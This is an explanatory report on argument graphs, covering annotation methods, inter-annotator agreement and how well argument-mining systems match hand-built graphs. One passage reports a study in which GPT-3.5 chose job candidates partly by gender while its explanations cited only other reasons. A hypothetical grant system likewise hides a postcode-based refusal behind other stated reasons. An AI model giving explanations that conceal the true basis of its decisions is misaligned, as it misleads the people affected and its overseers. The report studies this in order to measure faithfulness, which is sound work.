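# Faithfulness of machine-generated argument graphs and justifications compared with hand-built ones

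## What are argument graphs, and what does it mean for one to be faithful?

An argument graph is a diagram of reasoning whose nodes are statements and whose edges are arrows between them. Each arrow marks one statement as supporting or attacking another, and the arrows lead, directly or through several steps, to a conclusion. Logicians and lawyers have drawn such graphs by hand since the nineteenth century, mostly to show the structure of an argument in a text. Computer programs now produce them too. Some extract graphs from documents, or from the reasoning that a language model (a program trained to produce text, like those behind chatbots) writes out before it answers. Others build a graph first and calculate a decision from it. People then offer these graphs as explanations, and a reader who finds one beside a medical recommendation or a refused application will naturally assume that it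 shows the reason for the outcome. Whether it does depends on how the decision was made, which the reader cannot tell from the graph alone.

### Nodes, edges and two kinds of attack

Take an invented case. An office uses an automated system to decide on grants. The system refuses one applicant and writes a letter that gives its reasons. An annotator, a person who marks up texts for analysis, reads the letter and picks out five statements:

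- C: The office refuses the grant.
- P1: The applicant's income exceeds the limit.
- P2: The applicant left savings undeclared.
- A1: A dependant would raise the limit.
- A2: The applicant has registered no dependant.

The annotator then draws four edges: P1 supports C, P2 supports C, A1 attacks P1, and A2 attacks A1. This graph is hand-built. It would be machine-generated if a program had extracted, learned or written it.

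P1 and P2 each have their own arrow because each counts against the applicant independently. Diagrammers call such premises convergent. Linked premises support a conclusion only in combination, as "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human" support the conclusion that Socrates is mortal.

A1 attacks a statement, because the income might not exceed a higher limit. An undercut attacks the step from one statement to another without disputing either statement. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the argument "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." Replying that the lawn isn't wet rebuts the premise, while replying that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet but undercuts the inference that it rained. In the grant example, pointing out that the income limit doesn't apply to emergency grants would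 be an undercut, because P1 would still be true but would no longer support C. An undercut needs an arrow that points at another arrow, so Pirozelli and colleagues' program inserts an empty node in the middle of the inference and points the attack at that node.

### Where the graphs come from

*Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence* (Reed, Walton and Macagno, 2007) traces argument diagrams to Richard Whately, an English logician and archbishop. In 1836 he told students to find the conclusion of an argument, work backwards to its grounds, and draw the result as a tree. John Henry Wigmore, a scholar of evidence law, charted the proof in trials this way from 1917, and Monroe Beardsley's 1950 textbook used the circled numbers and arrows that are still familiar. Neither Wigmore nor Beardsley included support for the inferences that the arrows represent.

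Stephen Toulmin changed this in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his model, a conclusion rests on data, and a *warrant* justifies the step from the data to the conclusion. For example, a man's birth in Bermuda is a reason to presume that he is British, because a law makes it one. The model also includes a *rebuttal*, the exceptional conditions under which the step fails. The philosopher John Pollock later separated attacks on a conclusion from attacks on the inference to it. In his example, as Reed and colleagues recount it, an observer infers that an object is red because it looks red. Learning that red lamps are shining on the object removes the ground for this inference without showing that the object is another colour, since red things also look red in red light.

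Dung (1995) began a more abstract tradition with *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. His framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which attack which. It ignores what the arguments contain and has no support edges. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set of arguments if that set attacks every one of its attackers. In the grant letter, P1's only attacker is A1, A2 attacks A1, and nothing attacks A2. P1 and A2 can therefore defend themselves together, so P1 stands. This method can determine which arguments stand only after somebody has decided what the arguments are and how they conflict.

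Many recent systems use a richer version called the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. It is "bipolar" because it has support edges as well as attacks, and "quantitative" because every argument starts with a base score, usually between 0 and 1. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) interprets the base score as the initial credence in an argument, or its importance. A gradual semantics is the rule that turns base scores into final strengths. In most versions, according to *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026), the rule starts from the base scores and repeatedly adjusts each argument's strength based on the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

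*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a system checks the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. A language model supplies one argument for the claim and one against it. The supporting argument is that the works were once controversial, and it has a base score of 0.85. The attacking argument is about the lack of precise historical records, and it has a base score of 0.70. The semantics gives the claim a final strength of 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system labels the claim true.

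### Three things a graph can be true to

In the diagramming tradition, a graph is faithful to a text if its nodes and edges match what the author asserted and offered as reasons. Even drawing such a graph takes interpretation. When Reed and colleagues diagram an advertisement that recommends milk to dieters, they have to add the unstated premise that the reader wants to lose weight.

To test a program on this kind of task, researchers usually take a person's graph as the *reference graph* and measure *agreement*, which is how closely the two graphs match in their nodes and edges. One common score is edge F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the program's edges that are in the reference graph, and the share of the reference graph's edges that the program found. A program that found three of the four edges in the grant graph and added one wrong edge would score 0.75.

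A graph can instead be faithful to a body of expert knowledge. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built such graphs for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Their system, ArgEval, has a language model read clinical guidelines, list the possible treatments and build a general QBAF for each, with conditions on when arguments apply. One attacking argument applies only if the case involves an "eloquent" structure (a part of the brain that serves a function such as speech or movement) or if the patient scores 49 or lower on a scale of everyday functioning. The right way to check such a graph is to ask a clinician or compare it with the guideline. This would catch at least one mistake by ArgEval's language model, which listed the drug lomustine as a separate treatment instead of putting it under alkylating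 chemotherapy. Dejl and colleagues report that the mistake did no harm in later steps.

In the grant case, the expert knowledge is the office's rules. Suppose the rules require applicants to declare savings only above a certain sum, and this applicant had less. The edge from P2 to C would then match what the letter says but contradict the rules.

The last thing a graph can be faithful to is the process that made the decision. Suppose the grant system refuses applicants from certain postcodes and then writes a letter giving other, respectable reasons. The annotator's graph still records the letter exactly, but it is wrong about the decision, because a lower income and a full declaration of savings would not have changed the outcome, while a different postcode would have. An accurate graph of the decision has one supporting node, the postcode, which the letter never mentions.

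Something close to this has happened with a real model. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. In 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender. The researchers then ran a counterfactual test, in which they change one factor in the input and see whether the decision changes. They swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same. If gender had played no part, the model should still have favored the 26-year-old, who was now a man. Instead it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and still never cited gender. One question put to an old model can't show how often this happens, but it makes the postcode case less far-fetched.

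### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual words for this gap are *faithfulness* and *plausibility*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The graph of the grant letter is plausible but unfaithful. A graph with a single edge from postcode to refusal would be faithful, but an official who trusted the system might well not believe it.

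Jacovi and Goldberg describe an easy way to produce plausible explanations. A developer attaches a text generator to a model and trains the generator on explanations that people wrote. It learns to produce the sort of reasons people give, but nothing in the training ties those reasons to what the model did. This is most dangerous when somebody acts on the explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the explanation beside it describes how the model got there. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for that judge.

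They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and won't match what the model does on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find one. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which model, task or range of cases. Matton and colleagues measure this degree of faithfulness. For each concept in a question, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the explanations cite it as an influence, then take the correlation between the two. If the grant system's letters always cite income and savings and never postcode, while only postcode has any effect, the correlation over those three concepts is −1, the lowest possible score.

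### Why a hand-built graph does not settle the matter

The annotator of the grant letter did nothing wrong. The letter was the only source, so neither more care nor more annotators would have put the postcode into the graph. A program that reproduced the annotator's four edges exactly would have an edge F1 of 1 and be just as unfaithful, while a program that somehow drew only the edge from postcode to refusal would score 0.

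Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against answers that people have marked as correct, since those answers reflect people's views about what the model *should* do, and an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too.

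This is probably a little too sweeping. A programmer who built the grant system to decide by postcode could draw a faithful graph of it by hand, but only because the programmer has access to the mechanism. An annotator who has only the letter lacks that access, even when a human official wrote it, since people's reports of their own reasons are also unreliable. Hand-built graphs are still the natural standard for judging whether a program has read a text properly or captured what a guideline recommends.

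### Four routes to a machine-generated graph

Programs arrive at graphs in four main ways, and the route largely determines which kind of fidelity a graph can claim.

**Extracting argument graphs from text** is called argument mining. The program that Pirozelli and colleagues describe uses a language model to pick out the statements in a text and choose the main conclusion. It then looks for remaining statements that support or attack that conclusion, and repeats the search for each statement it attaches until it finds no more. At best, this produces the graph a careful annotator would have drawn. The program also determines some of the graph's shape. It does not allow loops, so its graphs cannot show circular reasoning, a fallacy that Beardsley used his diagrams to expose.

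**Extraction from a model's reasoning** starts with a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), a second model reads the numbered steps of a solution and lists, for each step, the earlier ones it needs. Its instructions forbid inventing steps and require each list to be minimal, meaning that the step would no longer follow if any item were missing. The resulting graph records which written steps logically depend on which others, but not whether the first model relied on those dependencies. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a reasoning graph as an output to check for errors, and explicitly not as the model's hidden reasoning.

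The caution is necessary because a chain of thought takes part in the computation and so can be mistaken for a description of it. The model reads back what it has written and builds on it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues by analogy that the text still need not explain the work. A program computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from the mathematics of counting, and writes down 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the earlier numbers to reach 42, but a reader cannot tell from them what calculation connects them. The program could even store every number with ten added and work just as well, while a reader who assumed the stored figures were the actual values would misread all of them.

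In the system of Freedman and colleagues, the language model writes the arguments and assigns their base scores, and a fixed formula computes the decision from the resulting graph. A user can therefore correct an argument or its score and change the result in a predictable way, a property called contestability. Dejl and colleagues call explanations of this type "faithful by construction". Jacovi and Goldberg would treat that as a claim to test, and the grant case suggests testing how the language model sets the base scores. If the applicant's postcode had influenced the score it gave to P1, the graph would compute the refusal correctly but wouldn't show that influence.

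**Translation of a trained network.** Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that one class of neural networks already has the form of a quantitative argument graph, with the network's units as arguments and the connections between them as supports and attacks. Such a graph leaves nothing out, so its problem is the opposite of the grant letter's. Potyka concedes that the networks are still difficult to understand because they are so large and dense. A smaller graph can instead approximate the network at a chosen level of detail, which Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, class as an "approximated" approach. The smaller graph is easier to read, but its faithfulness depends on what the simplification left out.

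## How are argument graphs built by hand, and how far do annotators agree?

The grant letter had only five short statements and one annotator. Researchers who need reference graphs usually work with longer texts, give several people the same written guidelines, and count how often their graphs match. For example, Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, annotated 402 student essays. Peldszus (2017), in *Automatic recognition of argumentation structure in short monological texts*, describes 112 much shorter "microtexts" that he and Manfred Stede created.

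### From text to graph

Researchers make some of the choices when they write the guidelines, before anyone reads a text. Stab and Gurevych's guidelines run to 31 pages and Peldszus's to about six. Both settle questions that argumentation theorists still dispute. Stab and Gurevych require each argument to form a tree in which every premise has exactly one outgoing arrow, so an annotator who thinks a premise supports two claims has to pick one. Peldszus distinguishes linked from convergent premises, but Stab and Gurevych do not, because the distinction is often ambiguous in real texts. Two annotators using different guidelines could therefore agree on what a text means and still correctly draw different graphs of it.

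The annotators then divide the text into units. In the essays, about a third of the words are not part of any argument, and a single sentence can hold two units. In Stab and Gurevych's example, a sentence concedes that technology complicates some people's lives and then claims that its convenience outweighs this. Their scheme treats the concession as a premise attacking the claim, but annotators often left such sentences whole, which loses an attack edge before linking begins.

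Next, Stab and Gurevych's annotators label the major claim (the author's standpoint on the topic), the claims that support or oppose it, and the premises behind each claim. A statement in the middle of a chain of reasoning is both a conclusion from what precedes it and a reason for what follows, so it needs a convention to give it a single label, and these annotators label it a premise. Peldszus's annotators first choose the central claim, then assign every other segment either to a "proponent", who defends that claim, or to an imagined "opponent", who raises objections.

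Finally, the annotators link the units and mark each link as support or attack. A link can often be read in more than one way. In one of Peldszus's examples, the argument is that a building should be demolished because it is full of asbestos, followed by the remark that someone might clean it up. He reads the remark as an undercut of the step from asbestos to demolition. It could also be read as a rebuttal, a separate reason to keep the building. Peldszus suggests deleting the premise to see whether the objection still makes sense. Without the asbestos, the remark about cleaning up makes no sense, but an objection about the nice view from the roof still would.

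Teams settle the remaining disagreements in several ways. The *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, require the work to go to an arbitrator after each stage. If the annotators' labels for the elements differ in more than 10% of cases, the annotators meet online before anyone draws a link. Stab and Gurevych used majority votes for an earlier corpus, but for the essays they discussed disagreements in meetings because the choice of premises depends on which claims an annotator has already chosen.

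### Agreement beyond chance

Raw percentages exaggerate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Most pairs of statements in a text have no link between them, so two people who marked links at random would still agree on most pairs. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge 100 possible links. Each marks 20 as real, and they give the same answer on 90. By chance, both would mark a given link with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The two graphs also differ more than the raw 90% suggests. The annotators share 15 links, and each marks five that the other doesn't, so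 the edge F1 between their graphs is 0.75.

Cohen's version handles two annotators and works out chance from each one's own habits. Fleiss's kappa, which both Stab and Gurevych and Peldszus use for most of their figures, extends the idea to larger groups by pooling everyone's labels. *Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

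In the example, this is 1 − (0.10 / 0.32), again about 0.69. Alpha works with any number of annotators and can weight disagreements, so that confusing two kinds of attack lowers the score less than confusing an attack with a support.

There is no standard threshold for acceptable agreement. According to Peldszus, Krippendorff considers only values above 0.8 good and would draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.8. The statisticians Landis and Koch use a more permissive scale, on which anything above 0.6 is "substantial". The annotators in the example would comfortably meet Landis and Koch's standard but barely reach Krippendorff's range for tentative conclusions.

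### The essays and the microtexts

Stab and Gurevych took their essays from an online forum where students post writing for feedback, some while preparing for language tests. The corpus has 7,116 sentences, with 751 major claims, 1,506 claims and 3,832 premises, joined by 3,613 support and 219 attack relations. Three people annotated 80 of the essays. One had worked on the earlier corpus, and the other two learned the task from the guidelines alone.

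On those 80 essays, kappa was 0.88 for recognising major claims, 0.83 for premises and 0.64 for claims. It was 0.62 for whether a claim supports or opposes the author's standpoint, 0.71 for support links and 0.74 for attack links. Correcting for chance matters for attack links because the annotators marked only 0.9% of the 4,922 possible pairs as attacks. They agreed on 99.6% of pairs, but people who marked attacks at random at that rate would agree on about 98%.

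The link scores also depend on which disagreements and links the researchers counted. The team merged its component annotations before anyone drew links, so disagreements about components did not lower the link scores. But both link scores were about 0.10 lower than in the team's previous study. Stab and Gurevych attribute this to leaving out the links between claims and major claims, which are easy to get right because the labels already determine them.

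The expert alone annotated the other 322 essays, about four-fifths of the corpus. The published agreement comes from the 80 shared essays, so it is only indirect evidence of the quality of the expert's solo annotations. Stab and Gurevych train their programs on the 322 essays and test them on the 80 shared ones.

Peldszus wrote 23 of the microtexts. Volunteers wrote the other 89 in response to questions such as whether Germany should introduce the death penalty. He asked them for about five segments, each with a role in the argument, and at least one objection to their own view. He then corrected the language, shortened long texts and cut irrelevant passages. The corpus has 576 segments, with 272 supports and 171 attacks, a far higher share of attacks than in the essays. One expert annotated the whole corpus, and at least two experts discussed the controversial cases.

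Stab and Gurevych's survey of earlier corpora lists a kappa of 0.83 for all 112 microtexts, but three experts reached that figure on only the 23 texts that Peldszus had constructed so that every segment was clearly part of the argument. The figure is evidence that experts can apply the scheme consistently to very clean material. It doesn't measure how well they would agree on the volunteers' texts or on a newspaper column.

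Annotators in other studies also agree less on links than on units, so the edges of a reference graph are usually less reliable than its nodes. For 226 Chinese essays, *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.95 for unit boundaries and 0.68 for the relations between units. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), alpha falls from 0.81 for components to 0.58 for relations, partly because disagreements about components carry over into the links.

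### Experts and students

The same 23 texts allowed Peldszus to compare three groups. The first was 26 undergraduates who had to take part as coursework. The second was six more advanced students whose course had covered the scheme. The third was the three experts, two of whom had written the guidelines. Their Fleiss's kappa scores were:

| Decision | 26 students | 6 experienced students | 3 experts |
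|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent or opponent | 0.521 | 0.604 | 1.000 |
| Central claim, support or attack | 0.579 | 0.658 | 0.945 |
| The same, with kinds of support and attack | 0.469 | 0.518 | 0.866 |
| Target of the link | 0.490 | 0.568 | 0.850 |
| Whole graph | 0.384 | 0.424 | 0.831 |

The students' low scores partly reflect confusion and lack of effort. Some nearly always chose the first segment as the central claim, even when the wording indicated a different one, and two marked almost no attacks. Peldszus and Stede (2013), in *Ranking the annotators*, ranked the students by how well they identified the central claim. The best six reached a kappa of 0.69 on the whole graph, so some people can do the task fairly well after reading six pages. The experts' lead is probably slightly inflated, though, because two of them had written the rules they followed.

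Peldszus and Stede also checked whether the students had interpreted the guidelines in conflicting ways. They started with individual students and repeatedly merged the annotators or groups that agreed best. If the guidelines had supported two stable interpretations, two large groups would have formed, each agreeing well internally and poorly with the other. No such groups formed, which is evidence against a systematic flaw in the guidelines. However, the method could easily miss ambiguous texts if each one divides the annotators differently.

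Even the experts sometimes disagreed about whether an opponent's segment was a rebuttal or an undercut. When one expert marked such a segment as an undercut, another marked it as a rebuttal two times in three, though this proportion rests on few cases because undercuts by the opponent were rare in these texts. Merging the opponent's rebuttals and undercuts into one category raised the experts' kappa on roles and functions from 0.875 to about 0.925. Peldszus and Stede think perfect agreement on this distinction is unlikely because the choice often depends on interpretation.

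Annotation is also slow. The students spent about 30 minutes on the guidelines and 45 on the 23 texts, or roughly two minutes per five-segment text. In a later pilot, one student spent 27 minutes reading and training, then 49 minutes classifying 59 attacks as rebuttals or undercuts. These times are a poor guide to how long an expert would need for a full essay, which averages 18 sentences in Stab and Gurevych's corpus.

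### What annotators are agreeing about

A high kappa is evidence that people who follow the same guidelines read a text in the same way, but much weaker evidence that their reading is right. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) argues that, in that related task, high agreement need not mean that annotators have captured the phenomenon more faithfully, nor low agreement that they have done badly. Guidelines can raise agreement simply by removing options, as the rule of one outgoing arrow per premise probably does.

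Agreement among annotators about a text's argument is not evidence of why its author reached the conclusion. Peldszus's volunteers had to mention an objection, so even those who had never taken one seriously would have included it. A student practising for a language test may argue for whichever side is easier to write about.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

Neither corpus has nodes for unstated premises. Stab and Gurevych's annotators mark stretches of text, and Peldszus postpones dealing with implicit premises. In an older collection, AraucariaDB, annotators did supply missing statements, but Stab and Gurevych note that the reliability of its annotations is unknown.

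An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is an *enthymeme*. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) studies 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration, each with votes from five annotators. In one tweet, the writer refuses a COVID vaccine because she would like to have babies some day, leaving unstated the premise that the vaccine causes infertility. Under the guidelines, an annotator may add only a statement that is controversial and that, together with the stated premises and the rule of inference, logically entails the conclusion.

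Annotators still disagree over whether an argument leaves something unstated. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), agreement (alpha) ranges from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, though the task and guidelines were the same. Differences in who annotated each batch explained the gap better than differences in content. A project that hired only the most like-minded annotators would have published the higher figure and might have concluded that the task was fairly easy.

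### Keeping more than one reading

Annotators use meetings or arbitrators to reduce several readings to one reference graph, so a program whose graph matches a rejected reading scores lower. Pirozelli and colleagues found a mild form of this problem. Their program often merged sentences that the reference diagrams had split in two, although the meaning was the same. They concluded that several annotations were valid in such cases and that a mismatch was not necessarily an error.

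Pastor and Oostdijk keep all five votes on each tweet instead of reducing them to a majority label. They train a model to predict how the votes divide, so a three-to-two split is treated differently from a unanimous vote. This captured the disagreement better without lowering the model's score on the majority label.

Votes on one label are much easier to combine than whole graphs. Suppose three annotators arrange statements A, B and C in a chain of support. The first draws A → B → C, the second B → C → A, and the third C → A → B. Each graph is coherent and has a conclusion. Two of the three annotators drew each of the edges A → B, B → C and C → A, so a majority vote on edges produces a circle with no conclusion, which none of them drew. Keeping all three graphs avoids this, but a researcher must then decide whether a program has to match one of them or reflect the variation among them.

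Keeping every annotation also keeps those that reflect mistakes rather than different interpretations, such as the graphs of the students who marked almost no attacks because they had confused two concepts. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), which deals with unmarked relations between parts of a text, uses annotations of the cues behind each label to estimate how much variation comes from interpretation and how much from error. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) argues that researchers should release individual annotations in any case, because separating interpretation from error would also improve single-answer datasets.

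*Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) treats a reference graph as a documented expert judgment, even in mathematics, and calls for at least two qualified annotators who work independently. It also recommends separate comparisons for annotators who start from raw text, from a fixed list of items, and from a fixed list plus a fixed way of breaking the argument down. If two graphs match under the last condition but differ when annotators start from raw text, the annotators probably disagree about how to divide the argument much more than about what supports what.

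## How closely do machine-made graphs match hand-built ones?

Programs can now find the statements in an argument about as well as people do, at least in some kinds of text. They are much worse at identifying how those statements are connected, and even worse when the texts come from an unfamiliar source. Published scores often don't show this weakness because researchers tend to test only part of the task. Some give the program the statements that annotators marked and ask only for the links. Others ask only for the statements, or for a label on one sentence at a time. Few ask for a whole graph from raw text, which is what a program must produce to graph a letter or a court decision.

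### Two ways of extracting a graph

Developers train a supervised system on texts with hand-built graphs, adjusting it until its output resembles the annotators' units and links. Many systems work in two steps. In *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026), a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on Stab and Gurevych's student essays first marks where each argumentative stretch of text starts and ends. A second, much smaller model, trained on microtexts, then classifies whether one statement supports another, attacks it or has no relation to it. It checks each pair in both directions, since "P1 supports C" and "C supports P1" are different claims. The five statements of the grant letter need 20 checks and fifty statements would need 2,450, so on long documents the program can skip pairs from distant sections.

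A prompted system works from written instructions instead. Pirozelli and colleagues send a general-purpose language model a series of narrow requests that work back from the main conclusion. Before this search, the model can merge statements that repeat or complete one another and rewrite each so that it makes sense alone. On the grant letter, a good run would start from C and return P1 and P2. It would then return A1 for P1, A2 for A1, and nothing for P2 or A2. This would give the annotator's four edges without a decision on every pair of statements.

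Optional steps then tidy the graph. One places any leftover statements and merges statements that support each other in a circle. Another removes a direct arrow from a premise to a conclusion if a longer path already connects them, so the program's graph lacks an edge that an annotator who drew both routes would include. The graphs also varied considerably between runs. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several and keeping the most coherent one, which seems sensible for a textbook example but could make a muddled author's argument look more orderly than it was.

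### What an edge score counts

Suppose a program reads the grant letter and wrongly links P2 (the undeclared savings) to P1 (the income above the limit) instead of to C. The other three edges match the reference graph, so its edge F1 is 0.75.

The score of 0.75 understates this mistake. In the annotator's graph, the office has two independent grounds for refusal, so the second remains if the applicant disproves the first. In the program's graph, the savings count only as evidence of a high income, so disproving P1 would leave the refusal with no support. Another program might get everything right except that it draws A2, the missing dependant, as support for P1 instead of as an attack on A1. Its edge F1 would also be 0.75, but its reader would understand the letter almost correctly. Even a graph that scored 1 would still leave out the postcode.

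The score also depends on how the researchers match statements before they compare edges. Suppose a program draws the grant graph correctly except that it merges P1 and P2 into one statement about income and savings, leaving three edges instead of four. If statements must match exactly, the merged one matches nothing, and only the attack of A2 on A1 counts. Precision (the share of the program's edges that are right) is 1/3, recall (the share of the reference edges that it found) is 1/4, and F1 is 0.29. If the researchers accept partial overlap and pair the merged statement with P1, all three edges count and F1 rises to 0.86 for the same graph.

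Matching is harder still when a program writes its own statements, because two good graphs may use quite different facts. Saha, Yadav and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *ExplaGraphs*, an early dataset for scoring generated explanation graphs. A program receives a belief and an argument, decides whether the argument supports or counters the belief, and writes a small graph of commonsense facts to explain why. The researchers combined several scores. They checked that the graph was connected and free of loops, measured how close its edges were in meaning to those in a human's graph, and used a trained classifier to judge whether it conveyed the right stance. They also removed edges one at a time to see whether the classifier became less confident.

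Removing edges tests the classifier that reads the graph, so it is not a counterfactual test of the separate program that chose the stance. That program could have based its stance on one emotive word and still written a graph that passed every check.

### Results on familiar texts

Cakar and Kristensson's headline result is a macro F1 of 94.44 out of 100 on the essays, against 88.70 for the best earlier system that they consider comparable. Macro F1 averages the scores for the different labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. They used the published split, which keeps the test essays out of training. But the score only measures how well the system finds argumentative text word by word, not how well it identifies edges or distinguishes claims from premises. The score is 86.97 when a stretch of text counts as correct only if both ends are exactly right.

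The result for edges comes from about 290 microtexts: Peldszus and Stede's original collection and a later crowdsourced one. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, reached a macro F1 of 0.81 at sorting pairs of units into support, attack and no relation. The researchers gave the model the annotators' units. They also sampled the unrelated pairs, which made up half of the 434 pairs in the test.

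The fine-tuned model's score of 0.81 on a balanced set of pairs can't be read as an edge F1, because unrelated pairs are much more common in a real graph. A tree of five statements has four edges among its 20 ordered pairs, and a tree of 20 statements has 19 among 380. In the test, the model found roughly 80% of the links but also wrongly marked 17.5% of the unrelated pairs as linked. At those rates, it would draw about three correct edges and three wrong ones for a five-statement text, giving an edge F1 of roughly 0.64. For 20 statements, it would draw about 15 correct edges and 63 wrong ones, and the F1 would be about 0.31. This projection is crude, since statements that are far apart are probably easier to recognise as unrelated.

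Training on annotators' graphs helped. A small model of about half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on those graphs, scored 0.79. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on the same kind of pairs with five examples in the prompt and no further training.

Pirozelli and colleagues' prompted system did well on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It found the right conclusion in 92.5% of cases and the right links in 80.6%, though the second figure excludes arguments where its graph shared fewer than two statements with the author's. Two raters gave the graphs an average of 2.92 out of 3 for "faithfulness", which in that study means that a graph adds nothing the text does not support, not that it shows how anybody reached a decision.

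The same approach nearly failed on two standard collections, where a statement counted only if it matched the annotators' exactly. Pirozelli and colleagues compare their link scores (F1, out of 100) with those of a supervised system that Morio and colleagues published in 2022:

| Texts | Prompted system, finding its own units | Prompted system, given the annotators' units | Supervised system, finding its own units |
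|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.41 | 22.88 | 55.72 |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 20.82 | 51.51 | 39.74 |

The score was only 0.41 largely because statements had to match exactly. When Pirozelli and colleagues accepted statements that were 60% similar to the annotators', the F1 for finding statements in the essays was about 0.82. It fell almost to zero as they raised the required similarity to 100%. The program usually found the right passages but with slightly different boundaries.

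Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finding units is the main bottleneck, which is convincing for the medical abstracts but less so for the essays. Even with the correct units, the prompted system scored less than half as much on essay links as a supervised system that had to find the units itself. Part of the reason may be that the essay annotations contain links only within paragraphs, as Cakar and Kristensson note, and a supervised system can learn this from the training essays. A prompted system that links a premise to a claim two paragraphs away loses points even if the link makes sense. Pirozelli and colleagues also describe their score of 51.51 on the abstracts as an improvement on the state of the art, but their system had the correct units and the older one did not.

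Newer language models do well on simpler tasks but don't remove the difficulty. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models without training any of them for the task. Each model received a topic or thesis and had to classify a piece of text as arguing for or against it, which amounts to labelling a single edge whose target is already known. GPT-5.2, the strongest model with ordinary prompting, was right 91.9% of the time on material from debate websites and 78.0% of the time on a second collection, where "no argument" was also a possible answer.

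The models' most common mistake in the second collection was to label a neutral sentence as an argument. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that a prompt about arguments makes a model more likely to apply that label. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When they asked the same question in four ways and took a vote, GPT-5.2 rose to 80.4%, and an open model from OpenAI overtook it, rising from 77.2% to 82.1%.

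Programs can't be expected to match annotators better than annotators match each other, so some studies score both in the same way. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026) asked annotators and three language models which sentences in research papers made a claim about something like a method or dataset. On 60 sentences that everybody labelled, a majority vote of the models agreed with the human majority at a kappa of 0.82. The least consistent annotator agreed with the other two at 0.81.

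The models were about as good at finding claims as a weaker member of the human team, though 60 sentences is a small sample. The annotators agreed much less about the content of each claim, with an alpha of only 0.46 for the relation it describes, such as one method outperforming another. A program's score on that part is hard to interpret because the annotators had no settled answer.

### Conversations and new collections

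In *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026) gave systems raw conversations and had them return all the units and links. The researchers trained some models on transcripts of *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, and prompted others with a few examples from it. They tested both kinds on other *Question Time* transcripts, on Reddit comments about the 2016 American presidential debates, and on conversations between people solving a mystery game together.

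A prompted model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which saw five examples and produced the whole graph in one pass, was among the best. Its results were:

| Test conversations | Units: precision / recall | Links: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| *Question Time* | 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.44 / 0.22 |
| Reddit | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.17 |
| Mystery game | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.08 |

Even on the programme that supplied its examples, the model recovered fewer than a quarter of the annotators' links. On the mystery game it recovered about one in twelve. When a model paired the right two statements, it usually labelled support and attack correctly, so most of the difficulty is in detecting that two statements are related. The models mostly linked neighbouring statements and missed connections across a conversation. In one Reddit exchange, a model had to connect "You are wrong" with "he's killing it", which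 requires following what the speakers are discussing.

Prompting beat training in Bhargava and colleagues' study, the reverse of Cakar and Kristensson's result, but the two comparisons differ too much to settle which is better in general. Cakar and Kristensson supplied the units and used very short texts. Bhargava and colleagues did not supply units, and their prompted models, at 12 to 14 billion parameters, were much larger than the trained ones.

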